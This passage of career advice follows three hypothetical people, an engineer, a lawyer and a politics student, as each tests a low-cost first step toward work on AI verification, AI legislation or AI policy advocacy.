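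The engineer's first step is to rent two kinds of chip for a weekend, run one downloadable model on both and measure how often the answers match. This costs little and needs no one's permission. The engineer should then send the results to three verification researchers and ask what would make the results useful. If none of the researchers suggests a next experiment by the end of March 2027, a trial project in model evaluation would be a sensible second test. The engineer has no reason to resign before one of these tests leads to paid work.

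A lawyer in Sacramento has spent five years at a commercial firm and supports SB 27. The lawyer would first check whether the firm represents an AI company, because professional rules may forbid work against a client's interests. If there is no conflict, the most useful way to test this route is to draft a two-page amendment that narrows the bill's exemption, for example by covering any model that outperforms those already in use. The lawyer could offer it to the bill's sponsor and to groups such as the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53. A request for a second draft would be a good sign. If nobody has used the work by the June deadline, the lawyer could turn to Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit that runs a legal defence fund for AI whistleblowers.

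The third person, a 20-year-old politics student in Leeds, doesn't yet know which measure to support and has no savings. Even if AI might match the best researchers within a year, leaving university would gain the student only a few extra months of inexperienced work. If AI takes longer, the student will want the degree, especially for a government job. The first step is to write one page for a waiting period and one against it, then ask to discuss both with the local member of parliament before the end of February. The student could also spend a day with a PauseAI group that month. If the student enjoys the writing more than the meeting, they should apply for research fellowships with the two pages as a sample, but if they come home wanting to arrange the next meeting, they should ask the group for a regular task.
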